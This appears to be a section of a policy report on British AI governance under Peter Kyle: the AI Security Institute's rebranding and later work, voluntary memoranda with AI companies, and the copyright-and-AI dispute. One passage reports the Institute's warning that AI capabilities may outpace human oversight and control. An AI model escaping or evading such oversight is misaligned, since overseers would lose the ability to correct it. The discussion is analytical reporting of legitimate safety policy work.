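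Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* ran the subheading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and reported that the Institute would drop ethical issues and focus solely on cyber threats. This was an exaggeration, since Kyle had also named weapons and loss of control. He told Onwurah that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination. Both may well be useful, but neither is a government team that tests frontier models for bias before the public uses them.

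Infosecurity Magazine also described the refusal in Paris as the first sign of the same change in strategy. The Institute's new description closely resembles Vance's speech. Vance wanted AI to be free from "ideological bias", and said that protecting a child from a predator online was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion. Three days later, the British government said that its Institute would work on child abuse but not on freedom of speech or bias.

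This doesn't show that Kyle was copying Vance. A new team and a partnership with the defence laboratory probably took longer than three days to arrange, and a British minister would have cared about child abuse without American encouragement. But the Trump administration's views were well known before Paris, and Kyle may have chosen words that would make the Institute more acceptable to it. If so, he gave up little of the Institute's existing work.

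### The Institute's work since

On loss of control, the Institute's later work was consistent with Kyle's promise of continuity. In July 2025, while he was still the minister, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research into making AI systems do what people intend. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft had joined by February 2026, when the fund reached about £27 million.

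A model that does exactly what its user wants can still help a fraudster, so alignment research is not mainly a defence against criminals. An institute concerned only with malicious users would have had little reason to fund it. However, some of the partners were companies whose models the Institute tests, so the project did nothing to ease Khlaaf's worry about independence.

The new work on crime seems to have started small. The research agenda that the AI Security Institute published after the renaming describes child abuse images as "one emerging area we are exploring", alongside work on how to measure what frontier models can do. Some later research was not obviously about security. In June 2026 the institute released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether an AI system admits to being one when a person asks. Later that month Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on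 working together on "advanced AI safety and security".

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the Institute's work was becoming a blueprint for other governments, and that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that had some similarities to the British approach. This was a shift from fifteen months earlier, when Vance had dismissed talk of safety in Paris.

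The Institute's access to AI models remained fragile. Later in 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute.

In November 2026 the Institute gave its clearest public warning about loss of control. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, and Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, they said AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

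The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed to the letter the claim that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, this is Burnham's own comment. In the passage he had just read out, the Institute was more cautious than the article suggested, calling it highly uncertain how far the process would go. The Institute was blunter about existing safety techniques, saying that they had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

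The Institute also had figures on cyber-attacks, which fit its new name more easily. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. The same progress makes attackers more dangerous and AI systems harder to supervise, which is a practical reason for one institute to study both problems.

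Burnham's response, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), returned to the word "safety". It promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and made human control the first of four principles for an international agreement. The Institute would publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries, and to AI companies that wanted an independent evaluation of their models.

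## Agreements with AI companies and the dispute over copyright

Kyle thought Britain should deal with the largest technology companies much as it deals with foreign governments. In an interview with The Times, which Sodali's consultancy newsletter *Hearts & Minds* (2024) quoted that November, he said he could not sit in Whitehall and tell these companies what to do, as earlier ministers could. He said they were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, so ministers should show some humility and use the kind of statecraft they had once reserved for other states.

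Kyle was comparing only spending on innovation, and the British state still spends far more overall than any of these companies. But his argument depended more on a second premise, that Britain needed the companies' investment and models and they could take both elsewhere. Ministers who want American companies to build data centres in Britain have to persuade them to do so.

The obvious objection to statecraft is that companies have to obey the laws elected governments make. A post on a personal blog, Velcro City's *let’s just act with a bit of [a] sense of humility*, accused Kyle of "flat-out capitulating to multinational corporations". Britain can't legislate for a foreign state, but it can set conditions for any company that sells to British customers, though the company may then leave. Kyle seemed to accept this, since in the same month he told the Lords that he would compel developers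 to submit their models for testing. At that point he wanted both statecraft and a law. In his Sodali piece, Chris Blackhurst expected diplomacy to replace the threat of legislation, which is roughly what happened on frontier AI under Kyle.

### What the companies agreed to

Kyle dealt with AI companies mainly through memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of intent that normally create no legal duties. He signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI in July. His department agreed one in June with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. His junior minister Feryal Clark signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025). The Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI memorandums all end with a statement that they are voluntary, are not legally binding and do not affect future procurement decisions.

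Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They would also continue Anthropic's existing research with the Institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. They intended to look for opportunities in scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for startups and universities. Anthropic's data on how people use its models might help the government plan for AI's effects on the economy. The first aim later led to a project when DSIT, according to Anthropic, chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, which would start by helping people find work and training.

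Cohere made the most specific promise. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), it agreed to give its latest models and expert support to researchers on two government fellowship programmes, one to teach AI skills to specialists in other fields and one to bring AI researchers from abroad. Cohere would also exchange good practice with the government on using AI in defence, which might include "informing the development of policy positions". This could mean a supplier helping to shape policy on buying products like its own, but the wording is too vague to be sure.

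The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) was broader. OpenAI and DSIT would look for uses of advanced AI across government and private business, possibly including justice, defence and education. OpenAI would also help identify ways to build the infrastructure in Clifford's Action Plan. Most of the concrete proposals were only possibilities, including OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas set aside for data centres, and a new programme to share technical information with the Institute.

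All three memoranda had a passage on security research, but none gave the Institute a right to see a model before release or required a company to act on the Institute's findings. Anthropic's commitment was the firmest, because the two sides said they "will continue" their existing research, while Cohere and OpenAI agreed only that they might start or expand such work. The memoranda may have helped keep relations friendly, but they did not establish the compulsory testing Kyle had promised.

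Kyle's agreement with Google Cloud on 9 July 2025 mostly concerned the government's own computers. According to the UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy*, Google would help public bodies replace outdated systems and would aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. Experts from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, would work with the government's technical staff. Kyle said the partnership could lead Google to invest hundreds of millions of pounds in public sector technology.

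When the technology website The Stack asked the government what it had agreed, a spokesperson said the partnership contained no specific commercial agreement and "sits outside of the Procurement Act", the law on how public bodies buy things. The training was voluntary, and Google initially committed only to tailoring material on an online platform that was already free.

### Partnership or dependence

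Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, answered accusations that he was "too close to big tech". The Guardian had criticised him for meeting the sector 70% more often than his predecessor. He said this came to 28 meetings in six months, or around twice a week, and that he would not apologise for doing his job. Twenty-eight meetings in six months is about one a week, so his weekly figure made the charge sound worse than it was.

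Kyle's stronger argument was that the public sector, which spent £21 billion a year on technology, could get much better terms by negotiating as one customer. Police forces, hospital trusts and councils had been negotiating with large technology companies on their own, and often paid full price. This argument is somewhat at odds with what he had told The Times, because the government had considerable power over these companies as a customer. But it made little use of that power in the Google agreement, which contained no commercial terms.

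Critics thought the companies were gaining more than the government. Kirkwood (2025) argued in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* that these deals would lock American technology into public services and make its owners harder to regulate. She found it ironic that the government hoped to build "sovereign AI" with an American company's help. She also objected to the secrecy, citing a government source who told the Guardian that the Google agreement had not been put out to public tender because no money was changing hands.

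That is a poor reason for avoiding competition, because free work can give a company an advantage when paid work comes along. The Guardian compared the arrangement with that of Palantir, an American data company that began working for the British government in 2020 for £1 and three years later won a £330 million contract to build a data platform for the NHS. Palantir won that contract in a competition, so the example explains why people were suspicious but doesn't prove that the cheap early work decided the outcome.

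Other evidence was more favourable to Kyle. The Stack reported that campaigners' claim that the Google deal would hand public data to an American company appeared unfounded. It also found that Google had won only £1 million under one government purchasing scheme for cloud services, compared with £365 million for Amazon. More business for Google might therefore make the government less dependent on Amazon, though not on American companies as a whole.

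The government had also shown that it could change suppliers. In Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told a peer that early versions of the GOV.UK chatbot had used OpenAI's models and that officials were evaluating Anthropic's. Changing models is fairly easy during a trial but would probably be harder once millions of people relied on the service. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* noted that the OpenAI memorandum left ministers free to take a better offer from Anthropic. It also suggested that regulators who came to depend on OpenAI's tools might be more inclined to favour the company.

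The most ambitious idea, giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, never became an agreement. Mitchell (2025), in *Minister discussed £2bn deal to give ChatGPT Plus to all UK residents*, relayed a Guardian report that Kyle had discussed it with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Two sources said it came up during wider talks when Kyle visited San Francisco. It would have cost up to £2 billion, and Kyle reportedly never took it very seriously. A government spokesman said, "We don’t recognise these claims."

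ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month at the time. At that price, a year's subscription for nearly 70 million people would have cost about £12 billion, so if the £2 billion covered a full year, Altman was offering a very large discount. Even then, the government would have been paying one American company for a service whose basic version was free, and many residents would probably never have used it. The idea seems to have gone no further than conversation, so it is better evidence of Altman's easy access to Kyle than of Kyle's plans.

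The government kept making such agreements after he left. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science*, reported a new one that December, which also covered clean energy.

### Opt-out or permission

Kyle could offer the companies cooperation through the memoranda without taking anything from anyone else. Copyright was harder because developers wanted to train their models on work owned by other people. Training involves copying huge numbers of works, and British law requires the owner's permission to copy a protected work unless an exception applies. Britain already had an exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of material, but only for non-commercial research.

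On 17 December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out four options. Ministers could leave the law alone (option 0), require a licence in all cases, even for models trained abroad and then offered in Britain (option 1), or allow data mining for any purpose with few or no restrictions (option 2). The government preferred option 3, which would let developers train commercial models on any work they had lawful access to unless the owner had opted out by reserving the rights. Developers would also have to be more open about what they had used. The government said it would not introduce this exception without transparency and a workable way of opting out.

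The government's case against option 1 resembled Kyle's argument about statecraft. Leading developers already trained their models elsewhere, and the government feared that stricter rules would drive away investment and keep some of the most capable models out of Britain.

Suppose a novelist's book appears in full on her publisher's website, on the site of a magazine that serialised it with permission, and on a pirate site. If the law requires permission, a developer that wants to copy the book in Britain needs a licence wherever it finds the text, and the novelist doesn't have to do anything.

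With an opt-out, the novelist or her publisher has to act first. The publisher can keep AI companies away from its own site with robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should leave alone. But the novelist can't edit the magazine's file, and if the magazine has not reserved the rights, a developer might be free to train on its copy. The pirated copy should be off limits because the developer needs lawful access, although some respondents to the consultation found the term "lawful access" ambiguous.

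The government recognised the problem with multiple copies and suggested that reserving the rights in one might also need to protect the others. Developers, rather than the novelist, would then have to track down the copies and try to avoid them all. OpenAI objected to having to recheck its data before every training run, remove newly reserved works and train again.

Requiring permission would also leave a gap, because copyright law applies where the copying takes place. If a company trained its model in the United States, the novelist would have to rely on American law. In Getty Images v Stability AI, a British court held that importing a model trained abroad could in principle infringe copyright, but only if the model contained copies of protected works. It found no evidence that Stability's image generator did. Option 1 was meant to close this gap, but it risked leading companies to withhold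 their models from Britain.

Under either rule, she would also need to know that a developer had used her book. Creators usually had no way of finding out, and this became the main issue in Parliament.

### Baroness Kidron and the Data Bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill covered a wide range of issues in how organisations share and use data, and the government had not intended it to settle the question of AI training. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the Lords, saw the bill as a chance to add protection for creators. In January 2025 peers voted by 145 to 126 for her amendments, which would have required AI companies to follow British copyright law and disclose the programs they used to collect material from websites. The government removed the amendments in the Commons.

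Kidron then focused on requiring developers to disclose which copyright works they had used. The Lords backed versions of this requirement by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May, 287 to 118 a week later, 242 to 116 on 2 June and 221 to 116 on 4 June. The government used its Commons majority to resist each time. Mishcon de Reya also described a sustained campaign outside Parliament, led by many of the major players in the creative industries.

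Kyle and his ministers replied that they wanted to address transparency alongside licensing and technical standards, instead of settling one part of the problem in a data bill. This was consistent with the consultation, which had presented the measures as a package. There was also a practical reason for care, since a small developer could struggle to list billions of works in great detail. But the government had called greater transparency "a prerequisite" for its preferred option. A duty to disclose what a company has copied is compatible with any of the four options, because it doesn't decide whether the copying is lawful. Ministers could have accepted the principle of Kidron's amendment and worked out the details later.

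Kyle later said he regretted naming a preferred option. It had encouraged creators to think he had decided before consulting them, and resisting Kidron's amendments probably strengthened that impression. By June he planned to deal with copyright in the comprehensive AI bill, which never came.

The two Houses eventually compromised. Kidron secured a deadline for the government to publish reports, but developers were given no new duty to disclose anything. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Act required the science secretary to publish two documents before 18 March 2026: an assessment of how each option would affect the finances of copyright owners and AI developers, including individuals and small businesses, and a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI. Ministers also had to publish a progress statement in the meantime.

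### The end of the preferred option

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared six months after Kyle left the department. The consultation had drawn 11,520 responses. Among respondents, 81% wanted licensing in all cases, 10% wanted to leave the law unchanged, and only 3% supported the opt-out that Kyle's department had preferred. Very few wanted the broad exception with no opt-out.

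Most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters, so these figures do not measure public opinion. Several AI developers also opposed the opt-out. They expected that if opting out was easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would be of little use. Creators feared that opting out would be too hard, so that developers could take their work without paying. The government conceded that it did not know how many works would remain available. That was a serious problem because the proposal was meant to satisfy both sides, and each side's benefits depended on a different answer.

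The government announced that a broad copyright exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government’s preferred way forward", but did not choose a replacement. In 2024 it had written that the "status quo cannot continue" and that waiting for the courts might never provide the certainty both industries needed. Fifteen months later it left the law unchanged while it watched court cases, foreign rules and the growing market for licences.

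The government had some good reasons to be more cautious. It now thought that an opt-out exception might not decide where many companies trained their models, because they also considered energy costs, computing infrastructure and other countries' laws. This weakened the economic argument for Kyle's preferred option, but it did much less to justify the delay on transparency, which the government agreed would help creators assert their rights. On transparency, the government proposed only to develop best practice with industry and experts, which might inform a future law.

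The UK government also planned to explore new protection against digital replicas, which are AI-generated imitations of a person's voice or face. It proposed ending copyright protection for computer-generated works with no human author, while keeping it for works that people make with AI's help.

By late 2026, campaigners were still asking for what Kidron had wanted, a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they use. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition for this, *Protect creators' rights*. On 27 August the government replied that it would look at best practice on transparency in a review it had announced in March.

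The abolition of DSIT had meanwhile left it unclear who was in charge of the policy. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she first asked which part of the government was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would publish its review and start the consultation on digital replicas, originally scheduled for the summer, and whether an interim report on labelling AI-generated content would still appear that autumn.
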